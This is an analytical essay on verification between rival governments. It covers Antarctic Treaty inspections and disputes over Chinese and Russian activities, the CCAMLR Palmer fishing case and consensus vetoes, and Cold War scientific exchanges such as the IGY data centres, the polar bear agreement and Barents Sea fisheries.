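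The American visits were unannounced but deliberately polite. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the inspectors to remember that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative, and that American policy was to keep it that way. The United States then published its findings instead of classifying them. CSIS argues that this made inspection look routine rather than accusatory. The evidence comes from American planning documents, which show what Washington intended but not how the Soviet government interpreted the visits.

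Moscow was slow to use its right to inspect Antarctic stations. CSIS attributes the delay to Moscow's opposition to inspections worldwide, which probably outweighed its interest in what its rivals were doing. Sending inspectors to the American station at McMurdo would have made it harder for Moscow to justify refusing inspections in Siberia.

Russia changed its approach in 2012, during a short-lived improvement in relations that the Obama administration called the "reset", and carried out joint inspections with the United States in January and December. According to the news report *US, Russia to conduct joint Antarctica inspection* (2012), the State Department announced the January trip two days before it began and said the inspectors would check that foreign stations met their environmental and other obligations. That year the two countries' inspectors visited India's Bharati and China's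 Zhongshan, which nobody had inspected before.

These joint inspections showed that two rivals could organise a difficult trip together and agree on where to go. They were less useful as a way for the rivals to check each other. Russia's year-round station Progress is close to both Bharati and Zhongshan, yet five years later the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's contact group still listed it as never inspected. Rivals on a joint team tend to inspect other countries' stations, since neither gains much from helping to inspect its own. The arrangement also depended on good relations, and the next two American inspections went ahead without Russia. CSIS nevertheless recommends that the United States and China conduct a joint inspection as a practical way to demonstrate cooperation, which is a reasonable aim provided that neither government counts the trip as a check on the other.

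The best-documented recent case is the American inspection of early 2020, although the main account is by Muntean, who led it. In December 2019 the United States sent the other parties the inspectors' names and agencies, but not their destinations. It notified the three chosen stations about 36 hours before the team reached the first, South Korea's Jang Bogo, so the Italian and Chinese stations had at least that long to prepare. CSIS calls the visit a surprise inspection despite this notice, so in Antarctica the term evidently means a warning of hours or days instead of weeks. The Americans did not tell New Zealand, which claims the area, that they were going there, and so made the point that a territorial claim gives no control over inspections.

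The inspectors came from the State Department, the Coast Guard and two scientific agencies, and each could gather information on any subject. They travelled on the Coast Guard icebreaker *Polar Star* and finished in five days, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*. Besides the three stations, they visited a specially protected area and a runway that Italy was building. Some of the reasons for the trip were practical and had little to do with suspicion. Aircraft bound for McMurdo, 200 miles away, could use the runway in bad weather, and American officials wanted to know whether the new stations might one day need rescuing.

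China's station on Inexpressible Island was still under construction. The inspectors were allowed to go everywhere at all three stations. They found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, and recorded no violations of the rules that reserve Antarctica for peaceful purposes. Military personnel were present at the Italian and South Korean stations, but the team did not report any at the Chinese one. The inspectors pressed China to submit the final environmental evaluation that the protocol required for its station, and China did so in October 2021. They also encouraged China to communicate more with its neighbours, and criticised the uneven use of the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES).

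Inspectors who visit during construction can see foundations and cable routes before walls and floors cover them. But much of the equipment that would reveal a station's purpose usually arrives late. China opened the station in February 2024, and American inspectors went elsewhere on their next inspection. The clean finding of 2020 therefore doesn't cover the antennas and computers that arrived after the inspectors' visit.

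That next inspection took place in January 2026 in the Larsemann Hills, a coastal area of East Antarctica where Australia, China, India and Russia all have stations. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) describes it as unannounced. The State Department made it public on 22 January, after the team had finished, and said the team was checking compliance with the bans on military activity and mining, among other rules. As in 1963, the list included an ally's station, this time Australia's. This made it harder for China or Russia to complain of being singled out, though it also took up some of the team's time.

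American suspicions were more open than in 2020. Alexander Gray, a former senior national security official at the White House, told Newsweek that the administration believed China was militarising some of its bases and had undeclared military personnel there, and probably intelligence officers. Newsweek's *Pole to Pole* reports that he offered no evidence. Inspectors can only partly test such a claim, by counting people and asking what they do. The accusation that military personnel are "undeclared" is also weak, because hardly any government declares them.

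Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not describe the findings of the American report that the parties welcomed in May. The State Department's January announcement, as Muntean quotes it, gave the purpose of the visit but no results. Neither statement supports a claim that the inspectors confirmed Gray's suspicions or cleared China of them. "Welcomed" is diplomatic language for receiving a report and does not mean that the parties endorsed it.

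### Who inspects, and how often

The treaty secretariat counted 60 inspections between 1961 and February 2020, or about one a year. Each may cover a single station or many on a long tour. Antarctica has 114 stations, 44 of which operate all year, according to figures from the managers of national Antarctic programmes that Newsweek cites. At that rate, even a major station can go many years without an inspection. When Australian officials visited McMurdo and New Zealand's Scott Base in January 2005, nobody had inspected either since the treaty parties adopted the environmental protocol in 1991, according to the Australian Antarctic Division.

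More governments now carry out inspections than during the Cold War. CSIS counted 12 countries that did so in the treaty's first three decades and 22 in the next three. But many inspect rarely. Of the 20 countries in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's table of inspections since 1998, 12 had taken part in only one. China has inspected twice, in 1990 and 2015, since becoming a Consultative Party.

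The United States has inspected more often than any other country, but counts of its inspections differ. The State Department's numbering is consistent. Its Bureau of Oceans and International Environmental and Scientific Affairs called the 2006 inspection the twelfth, two joint inspections followed in 2012, HSToday reported the 2020 visit as the fifteenth, and Muntean called the January 2026 inspection the sixteenth. In an analysis for CSIS, however, Muntean credited the United States with 17 inspections by early 2024. That figure appears beside the secretariat's total of 60, so it probably comes from the same database, which may list some trips in more than one part. The contact group's table, for example, has two separate entries for both Britain and Australia in 2005.

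American inspections have declined on either count. The United States made eight of the 13 inspections before 1985 but, on CSIS's figures, only nine of the next 47. After December 2012 it waited more than seven years for its next inspection and almost six for the one after. CSIS recommends an American inspection every three to five years, using American ships or aircraft. Australia, by contrast, inspected only once in the treaty's first 20 years but has been the leading inspector this century, and its 2020 programme was its most extensive to date, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*.

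Where inspectors go depends largely on where their governments have claims and transport. Argentina and Chile have each made six inspections, all inside the areas they claim, and Britain has made only two of its eight outside its claim. CSIS explains that these countries know the region, can reach it, and want to know what others are doing on territory they consider theirs. This leaves remote areas to the few governments willing to pay for a special journey.

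Because each government plans its own inspections, some places get two visits while others get none. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020) lists Jang Bogo and China's building site on Inexpressible Island, both of which the Americans inspected in the same season. A second team may notice what the first overlooked, and two independent reports are harder for a host to dismiss. But inspections are scarce, and the contact group's 2017 list included more than 30 stations, camps and refuges that nobody had inspected since 1998, or since they opened if that was later. Inspectors had last visited Argentina's Belgrano II in 1982 and Russia's Mirny and France's Dumont d'Urville in 1994, all of which are open all year. They had never visited Kunlun, China's summer station in the interior of East Antarctica.

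Aircraft can fill some of these gaps. In January 2010 Australian observers looked at Russia's Molodezhnaya station from the air and landed at another Russian station, Soyuz, which nobody had inspected before, according to the Australian Antarctic Division. A year later they flew over Leningradskaya, a station that Russia had not used year-round since 1991. Press and McGee recommend more of this, partly because it would let countries without large ships and aircraft take part. Observers can tell from the air whether a station is in use, whether it has grown and what stands outside, but they have to land to learn what is happening inside.

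## Recognising what an inspection missed and acting on a finding

Inspectors with free access to a station may still fail to recognise a violation. Governments may disagree about whether the rules forbid what the inspectors found. Even when a breach is clear, the other parties may do nothing, or the accused government may stop them from acting. Each of these problems has occurred in Antarctica or the seas around it.

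### Equipment with two uses

Satellite equipment at Chinese stations has caused most of the recent suspicion. Some of it supports navigation. A reference station is a receiver at a precisely surveyed spot. Operators compare the position calculated from satellite signals with the true one and use the difference to correct the system's errors. The corrections can guide a research ship through ice or a missile to its target. The Soufan Center's *A Geopolitical Blindspot* (2026) cites a 2022 Pentagon assessment that four Chinese stations, Great Wall, Zhongshan, Kunlun and Taishan, can work as reference stations for BeiDou, China's alternative to GPS.

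CSIS's *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station* describes plans to equip Qinling, China's newest Antarctic station, with satellite antennas that could serve civilian research or military and intelligence purposes. An earlier CSIS report, quoted by the Soufan Center, warned that the station might be able to intercept Australian and New Zealand signals and collect telemetry, the data a rocket sends back in flight, from launch sites in both countries. Both reports describe what the equipment could do from that location. An inspector can measure an antenna and note where it points, but after she leaves, the operators can change which signals they record, and for whom, without physically changing the equipment.

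Other countries have similar equipment. Norway's Troll base and the American base at McMurdo both have satellite ground stations, and Russia has installed reference stations for its GLONASS navigation system at several bases. If the parties treated such equipment as proof of military use, they would have to condemn much more than China's programme, which gives the inspecting governments a reason not to pursue the issue.

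Military personnel raise the same difficulty, since Article I allows them to do peaceful work. In his analysis for CSIS, Muntean argues that the bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests named in the article are only examples, and that it forbids all non-peaceful uses. On that reading, a listening post could break the treaty even with no weapons on site, but an accuser would have to prove what the listening was for.

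Anne-Marie Brady, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, made the best-known accusation against China. In *China's Expanding Antarctic Interests*, Brady (2017) wrote that China had undeclared military activities in Antarctica, based on ten years of research in official Chinese sources and extensive interviews. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported one of her examples, a logistics expert from the People's Liberation Army who helped set up the BeiDou-2 system. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, adds that army experts helped build a radar site at Zhongshan that could interfere with American polar satellites, and that China reported none of this to the other parties.

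Alexander Gray made a similar claim in 2026 without offering evidence. The evidence here is better, but most of it concerns a failure to declare. If an army engineer installed a receiver and China gave no notice, China broke Article VII, as nearly every other party does by leaving the military entry blank. Whether the receiver also broke Article I depends on its use. Brady herself wrote that some of China's conduct "appears to breach" the treaty. Specialists who replied to her work in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, welcomed the study but disputed her account of the scale of China's presence.

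China denies any breach. A spokesperson for its Washington embassy, quoted by the Modern War Institute at West Point, said China's activities were "consistent with the stipulations of the Antarctic Treaty System". China can also point to the clean American inspection of the Qinling site in 2020. Eurasia Review's *China’s Forays Into Antarctic Region Amid Growing Western Concerns* sets that finding beside the Pentagon's 2022 judgement that China's dual-use facilities in Antarctica were probably meant, at least in part, to improve its army's capabilities. The two American documents are compatible, because the diplomats' visit to a building site could not have revealed the intentions that the defence analysts were estimating.

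### Science or prospecting

The facts about Russia's seismic surveys are mostly public, but the governments disagree about the rule. The environmental protocol exempts scientific research from its ban on mineral activity, but contains no test for telling research from prospecting.

In a marine seismic survey, a ship sends pulses of sound into the seabed and records the echoes, which reveal the layers of rock below. Geologists use the results to study how continents broke apart, and oil companies use the same kind of results to decide where to drill. In 2020 Rosgeo, Russia's state geological company, publicised a survey of the Riiser-Larsen Sea off East Antarctica and described the region's oil and gas potential. In 2024 Klaus Dodds, a British specialist in polar geopolitics, told a parliamentary committee in London about the worry that Russia was prospecting. A Foreign Office minister told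 the same committee that Russia had repeatedly assured the treaty parties that its work was scientific.

An inspection would probably not settle this. Article VII gives observers no right to board a ship in the middle of a survey, and an observer who got aboard would find much the same equipment as on a university's survey ship. NZCity reported Muntean as saying that he had seen no evidence of commercial mining, only concern that scientific activity could eventually lead to it. That does not clear Russia, because the protocol forbids prospecting as well as mining. Russia's motives cannot settle the question either. The Modern War Institute points out that official Russian documents present Antarctic science as serving wider geopolitical and economic purposes, but a survey with a commercial motive can still produce good geology.

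A rule based on conduct would be easier to apply. Under Article III of the treaty, governments already agree to make scientific results freely available. If Russia publishes a survey promptly and in full, its rivals learn as much about the oil as it does, and the charge of prospecting becomes much weaker. If the company keeps the data, the charge becomes more plausible. The protocol contains no such test, and the parties would have to adopt one by consensus.

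The dispute will probably become more serious. From 2048 any Consultative Party may request a conference to review the protocol, so a government that hopes to weaken the mining ban has a reason to find out now what lies under the seabed. The American Foreign Policy Council reports that a significant number of Chinese experts believe, wrongly, that the protocol expires that year.

### Findings without consequences

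An inspected government does not have to act on the findings, though sometimes it does. China submitted the environmental evaluation that American inspectors had asked for in 2020. This was an easy case, because anyone could see that the document was missing and supplying it required little of China.

*The utility of inspections*, a University of Canterbury study, proposes an independent inspectorate, a formal schedule of inspections, and compulsory reporting and follow-up through the annual meetings. The parties have been unwilling to go nearly that far. When they considered a set of ideas for improving inspections, almost the only one they accepted was for the secretariat to keep an archive of reports searchable by station. The archive at least lets the next team check whether a station has fixed what the last team criticised.

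Inspectors also soften their findings out of politeness. The American report on the 2020 visits called each station "well-managed and impressive". The praise may have been deserved, but the stations depend on their neighbours for rescue, and sometimes for transport, so a government has good reason not to offend people whose help it may need.

Tamm (2018), in *Peace vs. compliance in Antarctica*, sets peace against compliance as aims of environmental inspections. The two could conflict because a friendly visit reassures governments that nobody is preparing for war, while a blunt report could make the next visit less welcome. But getting a leaking fuel tank repaired requires someone to name the station, say what is wrong and come back to check. Habits that helped keep the peace after 1959 are therefore a poor fit for the 1991 protocol, which sets detailed duties that stations can break without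 threatening anyone. Bastmeijer, in *The Madrid Protocol 1998–2018*, discusses criticism of how the parties have carried out those duties and borrows the phrase "the Success Syndrome" for the problem.

Other writers defend restraint. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that international law exists to manage conflict as well as produce cooperation. Delegates walked out of treaty meetings in 2022 and 2023 when Russia answered criticism of its invasion of Ukraine, and the commentary treats this as conflict that the system contained. In this view, inspections should assure governments that other governments are complying reasonably well. The Lowy Institute's *Eyes on the Prize* adds that the treaty system serves Australia better than anything it could negotiate today, so Australia should watch China closely without overreacting to marginal military developments.

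The argument is convincing for ambiguous equipment. A government that cannot prove what an antenna is for gains little by making a public accusation, and might damage its own right of access. The argument is much weaker for clear breaches, such as a government's failure to file an annual report, because the facts are not in doubt and naming that government requires no guess about its motives.

### The *Palmer* and the veto

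Fishing is a harder test than the stations, because cheating can be profitable. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which works under a 1980 convention, decides which ships may fish in the Southern Ocean, where, when and with what gear. *Research on the implementation and practice of the CCAMLR System of Inspection* (Feng, 2023) describes how CCAMLR checks them. Member governments appoint inspectors, who board fishing vessels at sea or in port and examine their catch and gear. Their reports go to the commission and to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Only the flag state can punish the ship. The Soviet Union was among the four governments that sent the first inspectors, in the 1989–90 season.

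Feng also found that catches have grown since 2017 without a matching rise in inspections, that inspectors at sea do not reach every part of the area, and that governments have not filed reports for many of the inspections they carried out. Every ship must also carry a vessel monitoring system, which reports its position by satellite, but the flag state runs that system.

On 19 January 2020, a New Zealand patrol aircraft photographed the *Palmer*, a Russian-flagged vessel, in a part of the Ross Sea region closed to fishing. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the Thirty-Ninth Meeting of the Commission* (2020), the ship was moving slowly over a productive fishing ground with equipment deployed, but its monitoring system placed it nearly 800 nautical miles away. New Zealand concluded that the *Palmer* had falsified its position data and its notices of entry and exit, and proposed adding it to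 the commission's list of vessels that fish illegally.

Russia replied that the position data, scientific observers' reports and an inspection in the South Korean port of Busan all showed that the ship had complied. It said the metadata in New Zealand's photographs showed signs of changes made on 20 January that an automatic transfer from the camera could not explain. It also argued that the commission's inspection system did not cover aerial patrols. New Zealand answered that it had sent Russia the full-resolution images and that the camera recorded the time and position automatically.

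Russia said the *Palmer* left the convention area after New Zealand's information arrived on 4 February. New Zealand pointed out that the ship had given notice of leaving one of the area's southern zones on 23 January, and that public records placed it in Fiji on 5 February. Fiji is about 2,500 nautical miles north of the area's edge, roughly ten days' sailing for a fishing vessel, so the voyage is consistent with the January date but not with a departure after 4 February.

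Many other members urged Russia to release verifiable position data, catch records and the observer's report, which could have settled the case. Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings* reports that Russia had given the position data to the secretariat but did not allow it to be published. An association of legal fishing companies offered to ask crews near the position Russia gave for the *Palmer* whether they had seen it or heard it on the radio. Russia demanded "neutral evidence", arguing that an accuser's photographs could not be neutral. The commission had no investigator who could have supplied such evidence, and no power to order Russia to release its records.

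The commission lists a member's ship only by consensus. Russia, a member, refused, so the *Palmer* stayed off the list. At the same meeting the commission listed the *Nika*, which had fished without a licence, because Panama, its flag state, had requested the listing. Britain recalled that Russia had also blocked the listing of one of its vessels in 2006.

China thanked New Zealand for its work against illegal fishing but observed that the commission had detailed rules for inspections at sea and in port and none for aerial surveillance. Several members replied that the existing system was robust. China was right, although its point also suited Russia. If the members had agreed beforehand on how to take, store and authenticate aerial photographs, Russia would have had less to dispute, though it could still have used its veto.

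Little came of the case. The commission had agreed to set up a group in which members could exchange information about the *Palmer*, but according to the Delegation of New Zealand's *Summary of information regarding the activities of the Russian-flagged fishing vessel Palmer*, nobody did so. CCAMLR's *Report of the Standing Committee on Implementation and Compliance* (2021) shows that members then failed to agree even on a standard form for requesting position data for surveillance. They also failed to adopt that year's compliance report, although ships had complied with most of the rules more than 92 per cent of the time. The system therefore handles routine breaches fairly well but fails when a government decides to protect its ship.

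Changing the voting rule would itself require consensus. But the commission already withholds the veto from members that are far behind on their contributions, though not from a government whose own ship is accused. In 2020, it noted that Brazil was more than two years behind and agreed that Brazil could not block a decision of the other members.

If an agreement between two rivals required consensus for findings, the accused could veto every finding against it. The accuser would therefore need a right to publish its evidence and take agreed countermeasures without a joint verdict. This is an inference from the *Palmer* case. A government could misuse this right to escape the agreement on weak evidence, but agreed standards for collecting and authenticating evidence would limit that danger.

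### Vetoes over krill and penguins

A veto can also weaken the rules themselves. A CCAMLR measure used to spread the permitted catch of krill, small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat, across several areas. The measure expired after China and Russia blocked its renewal, and ships may now take the whole 620,000 tonnes in a single place, according to The Maritime Executive's *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*.

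At the 2025 treaty meeting, several governments linked the lapse of the rule about where to fish to the region's highest krill catch in decades, according to minutes cited by Daily Maverick (2026). The fishery closed early that August and reached the limit again in 2026, according to Newsweek, so the overall cap has held without that rule. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) reported that the commission's members met in Hobart for two weeks in October 2026 and again failed to agree on new krill rules.

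When decisions require consensus, the default outcome takes effect if members disagree. The krill measure had to be renewed, so two governments could end it by refusing to renew it. If it had stayed in force until the members voted to change it, those two governments would have needed everyone else's consent to remove it. Anyone drafting a limit with an expiry date should expect its opponents to wait for that date.

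In May 2026, Antarctic talks failed to adopt a new protection for emperor penguins, even though the parties had already agreed on how to assess the threat to a species. Their environmental committee had adopted guidelines under which the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research assesses a species' risk of extinction against established criteria. The scientists followed the guidelines and classed the penguin as endangered, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. GMA News' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* reports the meeting's chairman as saying that China accepted that the bird's survival was at risk but "strongly opposed" the listing as "premature", and that Russia sided with China.

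Neither government broke a rule by refusing. They had agreed on how to assess the risk but not to be bound by the result. Politics outside Antarctica made compromise harder, since many delegations had instructions to limit or avoid contact with the Russians, according to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*. If governments want a scientific finding to trigger a protection, they have to write that into the agreement before they know whom it will affect.

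### Why no serious military breach has come to light

In the 65 years since the Antarctic Treaty entered into force, nobody has established a serious breach of its ban on military use. Muntean thinks deterrence contributed to this record and argues that the sixteen American inspections demonstrate its benefits. The inspections show that the United States can inspect, but we cannot infer from their number whether they deterred anyone, because that depends on what other governments would have done without them.

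Perhaps no government wanted to cheat. The CIA doubted in 1958 that the Soviet Union had military plans for Antarctica, and according to a more recent Lowy Institute commentary, remoteness and extreme climate still limit what China's armed forces could do there with existing technology. The fisheries record gives this explanation some support. In the same region, and among many of the same governments, ships have fished illegally where it was profitable, despite inspectors and satellite tracking. The comparison is rough, because a shipowner seeking one season's profit runs different risks from a government building a secret base.

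Governments may also have cheated without the inspectors being able to tell. A clean report is stronger evidence of compliance when inspectors are more likely to recognise a breach. Suppose, for illustration, that a station has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a forbidden listening post. If inspectors would recognise nine such posts in ten, a clean report cuts that chance to about 1 per cent. If they would recognise only one in ten, it cuts the chance only to about 9 per cent.

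How much a clean inspection record proves probably depends on what is being hidden. Inspectors or satellites would very likely have noticed a missile site or a fortified base, so the absence of any report is good evidence that none exists. It is not known whether fear of discovery or lack of interest kept governments from building one. The record is weak evidence of how antennas and receivers are used, because no inspector has had a reliable way to determine this.

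Archives could show whether states complied because inspections deterred them or because they had no interest in forbidden projects. A document in which officials considered such a project and dropped it because inspectors might come would be strong evidence for deterrence, while files with no sign of interest in such projects would count against it. The closest evidence so far is the US Navy's caution in 1961 over code equipment on its ships, but in that case a government was hiding secrets from inspectors, not giving up a forbidden activity. Researchers could also compare stations that inspectors visit often with those they have never reached, such as Kunlun. Finding undeclared equipment mainly at the unvisited stations would suggest that visits make a difference.

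A government could test what inspectors can recognise by setting up mock violations at its own station without telling the visiting team, then counting how many the team finds. The Antarctic Treaty does not provide for such trials, but nothing in it prevents them.

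## Setting up scientific exchange between rivals

In a scientific exchange, unlike an inspection, each government chooses what to hand over, so its rival learns about the shared subject but gets little assurance about anything else. Exchange is therefore a poor substitute for inspection, but it is easier to arrange. Before the Antarctic Treaty existed, American and Soviet scientists were already trading measurements from the Arctic, where both countries were preparing for nuclear war.

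*Arctic Technical Cooperation Amid Geopolitical Fragmentation* (Conway, 2026) examines three Cold War arrangements, covering geophysics, polar bears and fish. The organisers of each had to pick a problem, find a host that both sides would accept, and decide which data to exchange and what to do when one side gave less than the other.

### A problem and a host

The International Geophysical Year, which later helped to produce the Antarctic Treaty, began in April 1950, when a few scientists at a private gathering in Maryland proposed a third "Polar Year", after two earlier international campaigns of polar observation. As Bulkeley recounts in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY* (2008), the Danish meteorologist Johannes Egedal then argued for observations from all over the earth. This made the Soviet Union hard to leave out, since Russia alone has about half of the Arctic coastline.

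Scientists on both sides also wanted each other's research. The Soviet government had kept funding polar science while Western countries cut back, but it had classified its Arctic research wholesale in 1947. Soviet scientists wanted Western data to compare with their own.

The International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies based in neither superpower, hosted the project and set up a special committee in 1952 to run it. In theory, the scientific unions nominated the committee's members, so none of them represented a government. The Soviet committee's president ignored this and named two "representatives".

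The Soviet Union needed more than a neutral host to join. The first invitation went to its Academy of Sciences in September 1952, and Bulkeley found that most senior figures there avoided taking a position until after Stalin died in March 1953. The academy signalled its acceptance a year later.

Neutrality proved more useful once the Soviet scientists had joined, because an official who answers to both rivals has his own reason not to help one exclude the other. In early 1955 Lloyd Berkner, the committee's American vice-president, tried to settle the plan for Antarctic stations before the Soviet Union could announce an expedition. Georges Laclavère was to chair that summer's Paris conference, and Berkner wanted him to invite only the eight national committees that had already announced Antarctic plans. But Laclavère was also general secretary of the geophysicists' union, which the Soviet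 Academy had recently joined, and he had to think about his future dealings with the Academy. He sent the papers to Moscow, the Soviet delegate Vladimir Belousov arrived on the third day of the meeting, and the attempt at exclusion failed.

The host could not resolve a dispute over Taiwan's participation, and China's academy, which had joined in 1955, left two days before the Geophysical Year opened on 1 July 1957. Anyone planning an exchange that includes China should settle the status of Taiwanese scientists before issuing invitations.

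### What went into the data centres

The organisers created three World Data Centers to collect and exchange the measurements. Center A was in the United States, Center B was in the Soviet Union, and Center C was spread over Western Europe, Australia and Japan. Each superpower therefore had its own archive, and neither controlled the third set of records.

The design was flawed because national committees could choose whether to send data to Moscow as well as to the Western centres. Few committees outside the Eastern bloc did so, which disappointed Soviet scientists. In many categories, Center B received data for 1957 to 1959 from fewer than half of the participating committees. Requiring committees to send a copy to every centre would have fixed this.

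To persuade governments to share anything, the planners distinguished "basic data" from "final products", according to a study at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. They argued that a single reading of temperature or magnetism had no value without its context, so a scientist could safely give it to an enemy. A report that interpreted thousands of readings could stay secret. The planners then published guides listing what each country should exchange.

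The distinction was useful in negotiations but did not hold for every subject. A seismic record is basic data, yet it can reveal a nuclear test. The Soviet Union kept even earthquake information secret and took no part in the programme on nuclear radiation. It also withheld observations from sensitive Arctic weather stations until the mid-1980s.

Bulkeley describes how Soviet officials decided what to release in one field, oceanography. Eighteen men met in Moscow on 10 March 1958. They wanted all Soviet ocean data in one place, but worried that foreigners might then claim a right to all of it. They decided to store everything at Center B, handle the Geophysical Year's data separately and send only those data abroad. Foreign scientists could request what was on the open list, but they could not tell from it how much other data Center B held.

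The two sides could not agree on how to share satellite data, despite talks in January and July 1958. Stations around the world could record the signals from a passing satellite, but the sides disagreed about whether and when a station had to send its raw recordings to the country that had launched the satellite. The Soviet scientists needed foreign recordings more, especially from the southern hemisphere. In 1960 Center B published a tally of everything it had sent and received, which listed nothing in either direction under rockets and satellites.

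Military interest explains much of both the generosity and the secrecy. *A benchmark for the environment* (Goossen, 2020) traces the American request for worldwide help in studying the earth to the security concerns of the early Cold War. Armed forces needed to know about subsurface currents, magnetism near the pole and Arctic weather, and they paid for much of the research. But when the planners proposed reciprocal flights between Murmansk and Fairbanks to study the pack ice, Washington refused because the flights might expose missile defence facilities in Alaska. The military value of a subject is therefore a poor guide to whether rivals will cooperate on it, since it can lead governments both to fund research and to block it.

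### When one side gives less

Soviet institutions that could not release satellite data or certain weather records compensated by sending more non-sensitive data than the programme required. American scientists accepted this, and the two sides kept adjusting the terms informally for decades. Conway credits this tolerance with keeping the centres going through the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War. However, some Western countries still responded to Soviet secrecy by withholding their own data.

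The centres counted the pieces of data they sent and received, and Soviet geophysicists used the counts to persuade their government that it was getting the better of the exchange. This seems to conflict with the account of Soviet over-supply, but both may be true. There was no common unit for comparing a year of weather readings with a few recordings of a satellite, so scientists in each country could tell their own government that it was gaining more than the other side.

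Counting data rewarded the centres for accumulating it, and researchers left most of the Geophysical Year's data unused at the time, partly because they had no practical way to process so much. Measuring an exchange's success by volume encourages each side to send whatever is plentiful and harmless.

Some of the data were missing because of delays rather than secrecy. About fifty Soviet stations were late, and at the end of 1957 construction delays still kept eighteen Arctic stations from recording everything planned. A scientist in Colorado waiting for the records could not have told whether missing data were delayed or withheld. The Soviet delays suggest that participants in a new exchange could avoid some suspicion by marking each gap as withheld, delayed or never collected, although a dishonest participant could still choose the wrong label.

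The exchange was nevertheless substantial. An American survey in May 1959 found that Soviet contributions were above the world average in several disciplines, but weak on auroras and glaciers and unsatisfactory on rockets and satellites. The idea of unequal contributions also carried over into the World Weather Watch, a global observation and forecasting system that the United Nations approved in April 1963, six months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The participants gradually accepted that the Soviet Union would contribute half as much as the United States, and would do so in equipment and services instead of cash.

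### The polar bear agreement

Hunting polar bears for sport became popular after the Second World War, as Larsen describes in *Progress in Polar Bear Research and Conservation in the Arctic Nations*. Over-hunting severely depleted some populations. The Soviet Union had banned the hunt on its Arctic coast in 1956 and wanted the other countries with polar bears to do the same: Canada, Norway, the United States and Denmark, which governs Greenland.

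American officials proposed a meeting in 1965, and experts from the five countries gathered for the first time in Fairbanks. In 1968 they formed the Polar Bear Specialist Group, with one or two scientists from each country. It worked under the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a body of governments and conservation organisations whose participants already included experts from both superpowers.

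The scientists agreed that the bears needed protection, but their governments disagreed on how to provide it. The United States blocked Soviet proposals for a five-year and then a ten-year ban on hunting. In November 1972 the Soviet Union vetoed an interim agreement sponsored by the Americans. Norway helped break the deadlock by adopting a five-year ban itself and offering to host the final meeting. Canada, which had the most bears, mediated between the two larger powers. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also unusually good, and the five governments signed in Oslo in November 1973.

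The governments reached agreement partly by leaving the text vague. It prohibits killing and capturing polar bears but allows broad exceptions, including one for Indigenous hunters exercising "traditional rights", and each government interprets these under its own law. The agreement has no inspectors or international enforcement. Conway counts this as an advantage because it made the agreement easier to join. That was true of an agreement about bears, since a government that secretly allowed extra hunting would gain nothing that threatened its neighbours. Where a hidden breach could give one side a military or economic lead, the same vagueness would leave the other side unprotected.

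According to the Norwegian Polar Institute, the specialist group was responsible for compliance for three decades while the governments were formally inactive. The parties' meeting in Tromsø in March 2009 was their first in 28 years. A small group of experts can evidently keep an agreement going without ministers, though in this case the experts came from the same five countries they were monitoring.

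Some of the depleted polar bear populations have since grown. The Polar Bear Range States' *The 1973 Agreement on the Conservation of Polar Bears* attributes this to coordinated efforts and good management. It is less clear how much the agreement itself contributed. The Soviet Union had banned hunting seventeen years before the signing, and Norway had also stopped its hunt by then, so part of the recovery might have happened without the agreement.

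### Fishing in a disputed sea

Cooperating on fisheries was harder because Norway and the Soviet Union disagreed about their maritime boundary. In the mid-1970s coastal states began claiming economic zones reaching 200 nautical miles from shore, and the two countries' claims in the Barents Sea overlapped. Norway wanted a boundary at equal distance from both coasts, while the Soviet Union wanted a line running straight north. Stokke's *Management of Shared Fish Stocks in the Barents Sea* puts the disputed area at about 155,000 square kilometres, while Conway puts it at 60,700. The Barents Sea was also the main route to the ocean for Soviet nuclear submarines.

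Norwegian and Soviet scientists already knew each other. The Soviet Union had rejoined the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, the body that assesses North Atlantic fish stocks, in 1955. In 1965 the two countries carried out their first joint survey of young fish, as Hammer and Hoel report in *The Development of Scientific Cooperation under the Norway–Russia Fisheries Regime* (2012). When the governments created a joint fisheries commission in 1975, they could build on that work.

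The governments divided the cod and haddock equally and later gave Norway 60 per cent of the capelin. The equal split was mainly political, because nobody knew enough about where the fish lived, and the boundary was in dispute. Once the shares were fixed, neither side could gain a larger one by disputing the science, and the commission only had to argue about the total catch at its annual meeting.

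In October 1976 the two governments agreed to let each other's vessels fish in their waters. *Agreement Between The Government Of The Kingdom Of Norway And The Government* (1976), reproduced by the University of Oregon, requires each to give the other the name, registration number and master of every vessel it sends. Under its terms, the agreement does not prejudice either side's views on the law of the sea. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty had dealt with territorial claims in much the same way.

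Policing still looked impossible in the disputed water. If neither country inspected fishing boats there, the stocks would suffer. If only one did, that country would strengthen its claim to the water. If both inspected every boat, a Norwegian officer would sooner or later board a Soviet trawler in water that Moscow considered its own.

Negotiators met in Moscow in January, March and June 1977. That January, Norway arrested a secretary in its foreign ministry for spying for the Soviet Union. Norway expelled six Soviet diplomats, the Soviet Union expelled two Norwegians, and the first round nearly collapsed. In June, Soviet gunboats appeared in the disputed zone and their crews boarded Norwegian fishing vessels. The talks continued, and the chief Norwegian negotiator, Jens Evensen, privately reached an understanding with his Soviet counterpart.

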